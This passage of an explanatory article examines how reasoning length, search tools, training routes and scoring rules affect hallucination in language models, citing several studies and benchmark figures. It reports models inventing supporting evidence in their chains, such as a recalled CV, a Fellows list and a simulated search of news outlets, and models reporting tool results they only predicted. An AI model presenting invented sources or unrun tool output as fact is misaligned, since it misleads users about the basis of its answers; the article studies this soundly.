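| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Most of the remaining models showed no consistent trend. The two models with fewer wrong answers also improved on the other collections. Grok-3 mini improved by 8.0 points on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved by about 8 points on each.

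These changes came mainly from how often the models answered. Of the new wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b gave on SimpleQA at high effort, 95.0 per cent were to questions it had declined at low effort. The improvements came mainly from answering less often. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it declined in 93.1 per cent of cases and answered correctly in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES, where 71.5 per cent of the errors it avoided became right answers. One would expect this on FRAMES, because many of its questions are like the one about Princess Diana.

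Longer thinking doesn't always make a model readier to answer, even when it holds nothing on the subject. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about more than 60,000 terms and events that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Here gpt-oss-20b did better with more thinking. Asked what invented terms mean, it supplied an answer 55 per cent of the time at low effort and 41 per cent at medium. Asked about places, it went from 73 to 44 per cent. (If the question was simply whether the term exists, it was wrong only 4 and 2 per cent of the time.)

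The instructions may account for some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues told this model to answer only when sure, so at low effort it declined many questions that it could later attempt. It started out answering most of the questions about the invented terms, which left more room for it to begin declining. The figures also cover only the chains that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first.

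Newer models may be less sensitive to the reasoning setting. In a test from *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks statements against a simulated world, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8 per cent both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2 per cent without reasoning to 8.1 at the maximum, and most of that rise came from questions about causes. The test doesn't cover obscure facts, so it doesn't settle whether the SimpleQA result still holds.

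### How a guess acquires evidence

Two chains printed by Zhao and colleagues show how a model's own reasoning can lead it to an answer without new evidence. In both, gpt-oss-20b works on the question of when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. The correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, the chain includes 2011, 2012 and 2014 as candidates, and the model replies that it doesn't know.

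At high effort, the chain includes 2008 and 2004 as guesses before "maybe in 2005". It then adds a sentence announcing the award in 2005, which the model supposedly read somewhere, followed by a line that might be on his CV and an entry in the society's list of Fellows for that year. The model writes several times that it will double-check, then answers 2005. It had no access to a CV or a list, and the entry it "recalled" is false.

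Another invented claim, that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, did more damage. It appears early in the chain and can't be true if Mylopoulos became a Fellow in 1993, but once later steps relied on it, the right answer was no longer among the candidates.

Gemini 2.5 Flash went further when asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006. It declined to answer with 256 tokens, but with 512, the summary of its reasoning describes a "mental simulation" of a search in which CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents all give $2 million. The bond was $3,000. In the terms used earlier, the model had invented base claims. A reader who saw only the chain might think the answer had the strongest kind of support, because three independent sources appear to agree.

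Zhao and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, after the human tendency to look for evidence that favours what one already believes. They found that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appeared 45.7 per cent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's chains at low effort and 17.2 per cent at high effort. On FRAMES the figures were 68.2 and 26.3 per cent. The wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer chains, frequently alongside invented details.

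"Earlier" here means earlier as a proportion of the chain. The model's chains on SimpleQA were more than eight times as long at high effort. If that was also true of the chains with wrong answers, the point 17.2 per cent of the way through a long chain comes after more words than the point 45.7 per cent of the way through a short one. The measurement therefore shows that much more text follows the guess at high effort, not that the model settles on it sooner. In the printed examples, much of that text defends the guess.

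Using the extra computation to write several separate chains, rather than one longer chain, avoids some of this. When Zhao and colleagues had five models write 15 chains each and take a majority vote, wrong answers fell for all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Accuracy mostly stayed flat, and the drop in wrong answers came largely from more refusals. Presumably an invented year varies from one attempt to the next, so it seldom wins a vote. In a single chain, the first guess stays in the text and influences everything after it.

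### The same model with a search tool

Search changes the theorem's limit because the transcript now depends on the search results as well as the model, so the final answer can carry information that the model never held. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require finding obscure documents and combining their contents. With a search tool, longer thinking raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without the tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens and got no more questions right, while its wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

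This is the clearest result in the study, because the model and the questions were the same in both conditions. The extra thinking helped when the model could use it to run new searches and read the results. Search can also help when it finds nothing. Jung and Gonen noticed, but did not measure, that chatbots with web search often decline to explain an invented term, probably because no page mentions it.

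A model with access to a tool can still make up the tool's result if it writes its answer before the tool runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs by commercial models in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The software running the model gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer reported a result the model had only predicted. The software was partly responsible, since it could have stopped the model after the request. One open model called its tools in 61 per cent of runs under this software and 93.5 per cent under another interface.

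### Thinking as a way of remembering

Turning on reasoning at all often helps a great deal with questions of fact, even when no new evidence arrives. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 20.1 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4 per cent at the low setting, which used about 480 tokens on average. Its wrong answers fell from 24.5 to 14.9 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem if the model already held the facts but failed to produce them. The small model Qwen3-8B stayed below 4 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA either way, probably because it had stored few of the facts.

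It isn't obvious why reasoning should help recall a single fact that doesn't need working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question in two sets and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised that figure for every model on both sets, so it brought up answers that the models almost never produced without it.

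They then looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that part of the benefit came from computation alone. They replaced each chain with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from that. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on a checked version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on a set of template questions about people and things. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the fact that reasoning was on. The model performs calculations for every token it writes, including meaningless ones, and these calculations can evidently help it find an answer. But on the SimpleQA questions, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

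The rest of the benefit came from the content of the chains. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts in each chain and removed any that restated the question or revealed the answer. With reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of the same length. They call this factual priming, after the finding in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

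One example is the question of who was the tenth king of Nepal. The model answered Jitari Malla without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when it was given a list of the first nine kings, but when the list was replaced with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The first nine names don't entail the tenth. The list helped because it resembled the text from which the model had presumably learned the tenth name.

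Priming works better when the facts the model recalls are correct. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also written the chains, a search tool and had it check each intermediate fact. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4 per cent of the chains with only correct facts reached the right answer, against 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

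Hard questions would produce such a gap even if invented facts did no harm, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the details and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared clean and faulty chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate of the faulty chains against that of the clean ones and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Sampling noise may explain part of the shortfall, since some groups contained as few as ten chains. A simulation of choosing among chains also suggests a small effect. On the SimpleQA questions, expected accuracy was 30.2 per cent when the simulation kept only chains that recalled some facts, and 31.3 per cent when those facts also had to be correct.

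On this evidence, an invented fact makes a false answer somewhat more likely, but most of the raw difference probably comes from the difficulty of the question. In some tasks, the facts stated in the chain hardly affect the answer. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), replacing a correctly stated group of atoms with a wrong one in a chain describing a molecule changed the final answer in only 1 to 11 per cent of cases, while a corresponding corruption of the input changed it in 16 to 78 per cent. A model that can read the molecule from the question depends less on its chain than one that has to recall a fact.

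### Facts the model holds and facts it lacks

If reasoning retrieves stored facts, it should help much more with facts the model has stored than with facts it hasn't. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the opening of the article, cut off just before the answer. One passage about the Scottish band Love and Money ends by saying that three former members of Friends Again formed it "along with bassist". They counted the fact as stored if the model usually continued with Bobby Paterson, or named him when asked directly after the same passage. They turned reasoning off for this test so that the model couldn't work out the name.

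To meet the stricter standard of knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the bassist and two asking which band he had helped to form, and get each right more than half the time. By these standards, the strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking.

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 15 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded (the paper's main text says 20 rather than 15). The gains were largest where recall was weakest. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for facts from little-read articles and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones.

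Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped models trained to reason reach right answers to more questions and give them more consistently. This suggests that thinking does more than vary the guesses until one happens to be right, which would produce right answers to more questions but not consistently. Thinking may only vary the guesses in the smaller Gemma 3 models, which became less consistent. These models had no training to reason and thought step by step only because the prompt told them to.

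The encoding test may have missed some of the recovered facts that it classed as not encoded. Others may be inferences, and Calderon and colleagues describe how such an inference might work. A model that has never stored where Oasis first played might recall that the band came from Manchester and that a Manchester club called the Boardwalk put on new bands, and so answer "the Boardwalk". That answer is correct, but the same reasoning would have produced it even if the band had first played somewhere else.

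The high rate of encoding is consistent with the SimpleQA results. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were probably in the models' training data, whereas SimpleQA consists of questions that are hard for models. A user's question about a little-known engineer could fall into either group.

### Why recall gives both true and false additions

The chains about the kings of Nepal and the AAAI Fellows both list material related to the question, then take the answer from where the list leads. At each step, the model writes something that fits the text so far. If training left a strong trace of the fact, the true continuation fits best, and the list makes it even more likely. If it didn't, the model still has to write something, and it may invent a year that looks plausible in the list. That invented entry then becomes part of the text that the next line has to fit.

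It is hard to tell from a chain's wording whether a claim was recalled or invented. The chain that found the free-diver and the chain that invented a 2005 fellowship both use phrases like "I remember reading". Useful recall also doesn't have to look like good reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to trivia questions and raised its score on new questions of that kind from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. The chains didn't become noticeably better argued, and in many cases the trained model just named the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA the score rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, as one would expect if the model holds few of those facts.

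Rechecking an answer within the chain is a limited remedy. It can work when the model has stored the fact in another form, as it had with the celebrities' descriptions. But when gpt-oss-20b "double-checked" the list of Fellows, it drew on the same memory that had produced 2005, and by the data-processing inequality no number of such checks could add information about the year. The claims that Birendra was the tenth king of Nepal and that Mylopoulos became a Fellow in 2005 are both unsupported steps, because neither follows from the question asked. A reader who doesn't already know the answers would need a list of kings and a list of Fellows to tell which claim is true.

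## Do reasoning models invent facts more often than models that answer directly?

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card reporting the company's own safety tests of them. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts, OpenAI (2025) measured hallucination rates of 33 per cent for o3, 48 per cent for o4-mini and 16 per cent for the older o1. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly because smaller models know less about the world. It couldn't fully explain o3's result and wrote that more research was needed.

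Dozens of headlines followed, claiming that the new models hallucinate far more than the old ones. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, wasn't sure the result justified those headlines, and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, its internal test. All three models are also reasoning models, so we can't tell from the figures whether reasoning models invent more than models that answer directly. Later studies that compared the two kinds had conflicting results, partly because they counted different things.

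### Three hallucination rates

Suppose two models each get the same 100 questions, and each may decline to answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Declined | 8 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |

Model A gives fewer false answers than Model B, and a larger share of its answers are correct. But when Model A doesn't give the right answer, it is more likely than Model B to give a false one instead of some form of "I don't know". It gave false answers to 12 of the 20 questions it didn't get right, compared with 18 of 60 for Model B. Either model could fairly be said to hallucinate more, depending on whether we count all false answers or measure how often a model gives one when it doesn't get the question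 right.

The last measure can worsen when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the 8 questions it had declined, it would have 88 right and 12 wrong, and its rate would rise from 60 to 100 per cent even though it gave no more wrong answers. A model that declined every question would also get a perfect score.

OpenAI's card doesn't say which measure it uses. If accuracy and hallucination were both shares of the answers given, they should add up to 100 per cent, but on PersonQA they add up to 63 for o1 and 92 for o3. Most likely both are shares of all questions, and the remainder is what the model declined. On that reading, the results look like this:

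| PersonQA, per 100 questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Declined | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The worst model is now o3 rather than o4-mini. More importantly, o3 declined 29 fewer questions per hundred than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. This agrees with OpenAI's comment that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The two models differ much less on SimpleQA, where o1 got 44 per cent of questions wrong and o3 got 51 per cent wrong. By the same arithmetic, o1 declined only 9 SimpleQA questions in a hundred, so o3 could attempt at most 9 more.

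If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, o1 is better than o3, by 31 points to 26. If a wrong answer does only half that much harm, o3 is better.

### Does the training route matter?

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly, and grouped the reasoning models by how their developers had trained them. Developers of large commercial models usually start with supervised fine-tuning on written chains of reasoning and then use reinforcement learning. Some developers use only reinforcement learning, while others use only fine-tuning, usually on chains written by a stronger model, which is called distillation.

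The models answered from memory. The questions came from SimpleQA and from TriviaQA, a larger and easier collection of trivia. Some of the results, in per cent of questions answered correctly:

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
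| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both collections. All three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA. The five trained with fine-tuning alone all had a lower average over the two collections, though Qwen3-14B's fell by only 0.4 points.

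Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. But they measured accuracy, which counts "I don't know" and a confident invention as the same failure, so a model that became more cautious would appear to hallucinate more.

Yao and colleagues blame the errors on two behaviours. One is flaw repetition, in which a chain keeps repeating the same mistaken idea. DeepMath-Zero was asked to recall what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It invented a line beginning "Life is a game of fear", repeated it with small variations, and never produced a valid answer. The study also counts this as a hallucinated output, although the user never receives the false quotation as an answer.

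The other behaviour is think-answer mismatch, in which the model's answer differs from the conclusion of its chain of reasoning. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was asked to name the founder of a band called the Red Hot Peppers. Its chain settled, with some doubts, on Freddie Keppard, the answer in the dataset, but the model then answered Fred Hager.

Flaw repetition and mismatches were both more common in the models that had skipped a training stage, but neither explains most of those models' errors. An AI judge found flaw repetition in 15 to 18 per cent of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs and in about 6 per cent of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. It found mismatches in no more than 5 per cent of any model's wrong outputs. So the judge found neither fault in at least three-quarters of each model's wrong outputs.

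Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.12 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. It grew in the three models they tested that had skipped a stage, but one of these, a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, still ended up at 0.127, hardly worse than GLM-4-Z1-32B.

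A further experiment should not count as evidence, because its table of results probably repeats the earlier results by mistake. The experiment trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Nine of the ten accuracies reported for the probes are identical, to the decimal, to the models' own scores on TriviaQA. One probe has a reported accuracy of 15.5 per cent, for a model that gets 15.5 per cent of questions right, though predicting "wrong" every time would have scored 84.5 per cent.

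The study gives some evidence against one rival explanation, that extra training overwrites stored facts. Of the four models examined, DeepMath-Zero's weights had changed least, yet it lost 20 points on TriviaQA, while GLM-4-Z1-32B improved even though its weights had changed most.

The study can't isolate the effect of the training route, because Yao and colleagues trained none of the models themselves, and the models differ in size, developer and training data. The baselines also differ. Three of the four models with both stages were compared with versions that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, while the others were compared with base models, which lack that tuning. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3-32B, where the two columns show the same model with reasoning off and on. It did slightly better on both collections with reasoning on, but this doesn't show how the training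 route affects the results.

### Questions with nothing to recall

Asking about something that doesn't exist removes the difficulty with accuracy, because the only good response is to decline or to question the premise. The hallucination rate is then the share of questions the model answers as if the thing were real. Jung and Gonen, whose invented terms came up earlier, report that reasoning models do worse on this test than other models.

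Jung and Gonen's figures support a weaker conclusion. Asked what an invented term means, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 supplied a meaning 67 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 26 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. But Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, did worst on every type of question, with a rate of 87 per cent on this one. Gemini 2.5 Pro does reason before it answers, and its rate was 40 per cent, but Jung and Gonen group it with the proprietary models instead of the reasoning models. They also didn't compare the reasoning models with the models they were built from, which for the distilled model was Qwen2.5-32B.

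Other changes to a model, made for reasons unrelated to chains of reasoning, make just as much difference. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the Llama models' rate on meanings from 26 to 51 per cent. SaulLM, a version of Mistral 7B specialised in law, answered questions about invented legal terms 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the original. Specialising Gemma 3 4B in medicine instead cut its rate on invented medical terms from 90 to 47 per cent.

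How the user phrases the question matters even more. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 accepted an invented term as real only 9 per cent of the time when asked outright whether the term existed. The rate rose to 67 per cent when the question asked what the term meant, which assumes that it has a meaning. So the model can often reject invented terms, but a question that presupposes the term doesn't trigger that check.

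A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. Llama 3.1 8B and the two small Qwen models declined most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to decline more often on real, common ones. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false information in 11 of them. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there seemed to be no well-known event of that name, but then made up a story about a derailment that grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta.

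Unanswerable questions don't always involve invented names. A user might ask what the last inspection of a bridge cost when no document gives the price. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to cover a wide range of such cases. According to Jung and Gonen, its results show that fine-tuning models for reasoning makes them worse at declining to answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that something in the training of reasoning models makes them invent more, but it is little evidence of how the thinking a model does before a particular answer affects invention.

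### Questions answered by the evidence supplied

*HalluWorld* (2026) tests the effect of thinking by switching it off. The models have the relevant evidence in front of them, so they don't have to recall it. The tests use the simulated grid world mentioned earlier, positions from chess games, and long logs of commands typed into a computer. Any answer that is false of the grid, board or computer counts as a hallucination, which is a broader sense of the word than most people would use.

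| Setting | Model | Wrong, reasoning off | Wrong, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Command logs | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Command logs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 17.8% |
| Grid world | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Grid world | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 7.7% |

In one of the chess tasks, the model reads a list of 25 to 88 moves, without seeing the board, and has to count the pieces captured. GPT-5.5 got this wrong 85.4 per cent of the time without reasoning, but made no mistakes with it. The moves determine the answer, so the model only needs enough tokens to work it out. The test somewhat exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because models usually had 256 tokens for the answer and about 16,000 for thinking.

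Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's small rise in the grid world comes from the questions about causes, which ask for predictions, such as which tiles will be under water after a certain number of steps. Sonnet got 19.7 per cent of these wrong without reasoning and 27.1 per cent wrong at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent with medium reasoning, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 25 per cent throughout. *HalluWorld* hypothesizes that a longer chain gives a model more opportunities to make up intermediate states instead of relying on what it has observed. The paper compares this to earlier results showing that models that read images can also hallucinate more when they reason for longer.

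The right answer to some of the command-log questions is "cannot determine", and these were the hardest questions for both models whose reasoning was varied. GPT-5.5 got 19.2 per cent of them wrong with reasoning off, 23.1 at medium effort, 15.7 at high effort and 21.4 at the highest setting. *HalluWorld* interprets this as evidence that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention. But there were only a little over a hundred such questions, so the difference between no reasoning and medium reasoning is about four answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on the same questions fell slightly, from 41.3 to 35.6 per cent. It seems safer to conclude that reasoning helps a great deal with working things out but has no clear effect on recognising that the evidence is insufficient.

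### Why training might reward a guess

According to Jung and Gonen's summary, Kalai and colleagues proposed in September 2025 that training procedures encourage models to answer when they are uncertain rather than admit that they don't know.

Suppose a test or a training reward gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses would get two or three right and the rest wrong, but it would still score higher than a model that declined them all.

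Now suppose each wrong answer costs $w$ points. The expected score from guessing becomes

$$p - w(1-p),$$

which is greater than zero only if

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. That threshold rises to 75 per cent with a penalty of three points.

This applies to any model graded in this way, whether or not it reasons. To explain why reasoning models in particular might guess more, we also have to assume that their reinforcement learning strengthens the habit. That is plausible, since a reward for right answers alone gives the model no reason to decline. The habit might then carry over from algebra problems to questions about birthdays, though the arithmetic doesn't establish that it does. The drop in declined questions from o1 to o3 and the AbstentionBench result both fit this explanation, but other changes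 that OpenAI made between the two models could also account for the drop.

It would count against the account if a model still guessed as much after training that penalized wrong answers, or if a model still declined to answer as often after long training that rewarded only right answers.

On the full set of invented terms and events, Llama 3.1 8B gave an answer 7 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73 per cent. If both developers wanted good scores on tests that reward guessing, that shared incentive can't explain a tenfold difference. The details of how each developer trained its model must matter a great deal, and the incentive may be only a minor influence. gpt-oss-20b declined more of the invented terms when it thought for longer, which is also hard to explain by a fixed habit of guessing.

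### Leading models in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one (the penalty described above) and gives zero for a refusal. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

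The firm's "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right. Model A's rate was 60 per cent. The rate can change quickly between versions of a model. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than any other model but had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

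The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. The lowest rate on it is 4 per cent, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at the other end, with 59 per cent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All of these are reasoning models, so whether a model reasons can't explain the difference between their rates.

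Ignorance doesn't explain it either, since GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answers correctly. Fable gets 79 per cent right at maximum effort and scores 67, so about 12 per cent of its answers must be wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent, which makes it almost identical to Model A in the example. The two Gemini models can't be answering more than about 4 per cent of all questions wrongly, but because no model except Fable scores above 64, they can't be getting more than about two-thirds right. A user who moved from Gemini to Fable would get at least a dozen more right answers per hundred questions, and at least seven or eight more wrong ones.

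The lowest rates can mean very little. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't reason, first with a rate of 1 per cent. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers and nearly always declines to answer.

More reasoning effort does not affect these models in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 12 or 13 per cent of questions wrongly at each of its three highest settings, while its right answers rose slightly, from 77 to 79 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon may give more wrong answers with more effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, Artificial Analysis reported in October that its rate of wrong answers was 11 per cent at high effort, compared with 4 per cent at medium effort. Zhao and colleagues also found mixed effects in older models, where longer thinking changed how many wrong answers a model gave mainly by changing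 how often it answered.

Willingness to answer therefore explains more of these differences than reasoning does. For AA-Omniscience this is partly true by definition, since its hallucination rate measures little besides willingness to answer. The PersonQA figures are stronger evidence because they count wrong answers among all questions, and o3's increase in wrong answers came with a large drop in the number of questions it declined.

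A model's willingness to answer must come largely from its training, as the change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro suggests, so in a broad sense training is the underlying cause. Yao and colleagues make the narrower claim that training in two stages is safe and training in only one is harmful. That is a reasonable guess based on a dozen mismatched models.

Turning reasoning on usually makes a model more accurate when it has stored the answer or can work it out from the evidence supplied. The clearest exception is the Claude models' predictions in the grid world. To separate the possible causes, researchers could train two versions of one base model to reason, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and report each version's right, wrong and declined answers with reasoning on and off.

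## Does one unsupported claim spoil the rest of a long chain?

All the chain's conclusions about corrosion in the bridge example depend on the bridge being steel, which is not stated anywhere in the example. A reasoning model may write thousands of sentences before it answers. If each sentence has a small chance of being wrong, and later ones build on earlier ones, a long chain seems almost certain to contain an error.

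### The multiplication argument

Suppose each step of a chain is right with probability $p$, whatever happens at the other steps, and the model never repairs a mistake. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is then $p^n$. At 99 per cent per step, the chance that a chain of 100 steps contains no mistake is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

At 1,000 steps the chance is about one in 23,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In 2023 he applied it to single tokens and concluded that models that write one token after another are doomed to fail on long outputs.

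The same formula can also make long chains look promising. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length $H$ at which the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point allows a chain ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that errors are never corrected.

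The formula is also a stricter test than checking the final answer, because a chain with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. This happened in some of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined.

### Hume's regress and Adams's bound

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that repeated doubt should reduce any belief to nothing. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people misapply them, so anyone who works out a proof should allow for their own record of mistakes. That allowance is also a judgment that may be mistaken, so it needs a further allowance, and so on without end. Each allowance lowers the original confidence, until the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence". Hume thought nobody could live by this argument, because we can't help forming judgments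 any more than we can help breathing.

The standard reply comes from Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, who pointed out that a favourable check ought to strengthen a belief (Millican 2018, *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*). Suppose a student solves a quadratic equation, looks up her past results and finds that she usually gets them right. She may have miscounted, but the finding is still a reason to trust her solution. Hume himself wrote a few paragraphs earlier that a mathematician grows more confident every time he goes over his proof. Even endless reductions can also leave some confidence. If the first doubt removes 5 percentage points and each later one removes half as much as the one before, the total loss never exceeds 10.

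Millican suggests that Hume may have used the wrong model of repeated uncertainty. An accumulator bet pays out only if every prediction in a list comes true, so each added prediction makes winning less likely. Each extra witness to a single event, by contrast, adds a little support, even if that witness is right only 51 per cent of the time. A chain of thought contains both patterns. Steps that build on one another resemble the accumulator, while a second derivation of the same result resembles another witness, as long as it doesn't repeat the first one's source of error. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly "checked" its invented list of AAAI Fellows, it relied on the same source that had produced the list, so the checks added no independent support.

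The American philosopher Ernest Adams studied how doubt passes from the premises of a valid argument to its conclusion. His main theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits originally to Patrick Suppes, defines the uncertainty of a claim as $U = 1 - P$, where $P$ is its probability. If premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ entail a conclusion $C$, then

$$U(C) \le U(A_1) + U(A_2) + \dots + U(A_n).$$

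If twenty premises are each 98 per cent probable, their uncertainties add up to 40 per cent, so the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 60 per cent probable, however the premises are related. If they are independent, the guaranteed minimum rises to $0.98^{20}$, or 67 per cent. The conclusion's probability falls to exactly 60 per cent if no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is.

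Because the theorem assumes that the argument is valid, only the number and probability of the premises matter, not the number of steps. If a valid chain of ten thousand steps starts from certain claims and adds two premises that are each 98 per cent probable, its conclusion is at least 96 per cent probable. This is why machine-checked proofs can run to millions of lines and still hold. In an ordinary chain, each inference is uncertain too. Applying the theorem there means adding "this line follows from the ones above" as a premise at every step, so the number of steps matters again.

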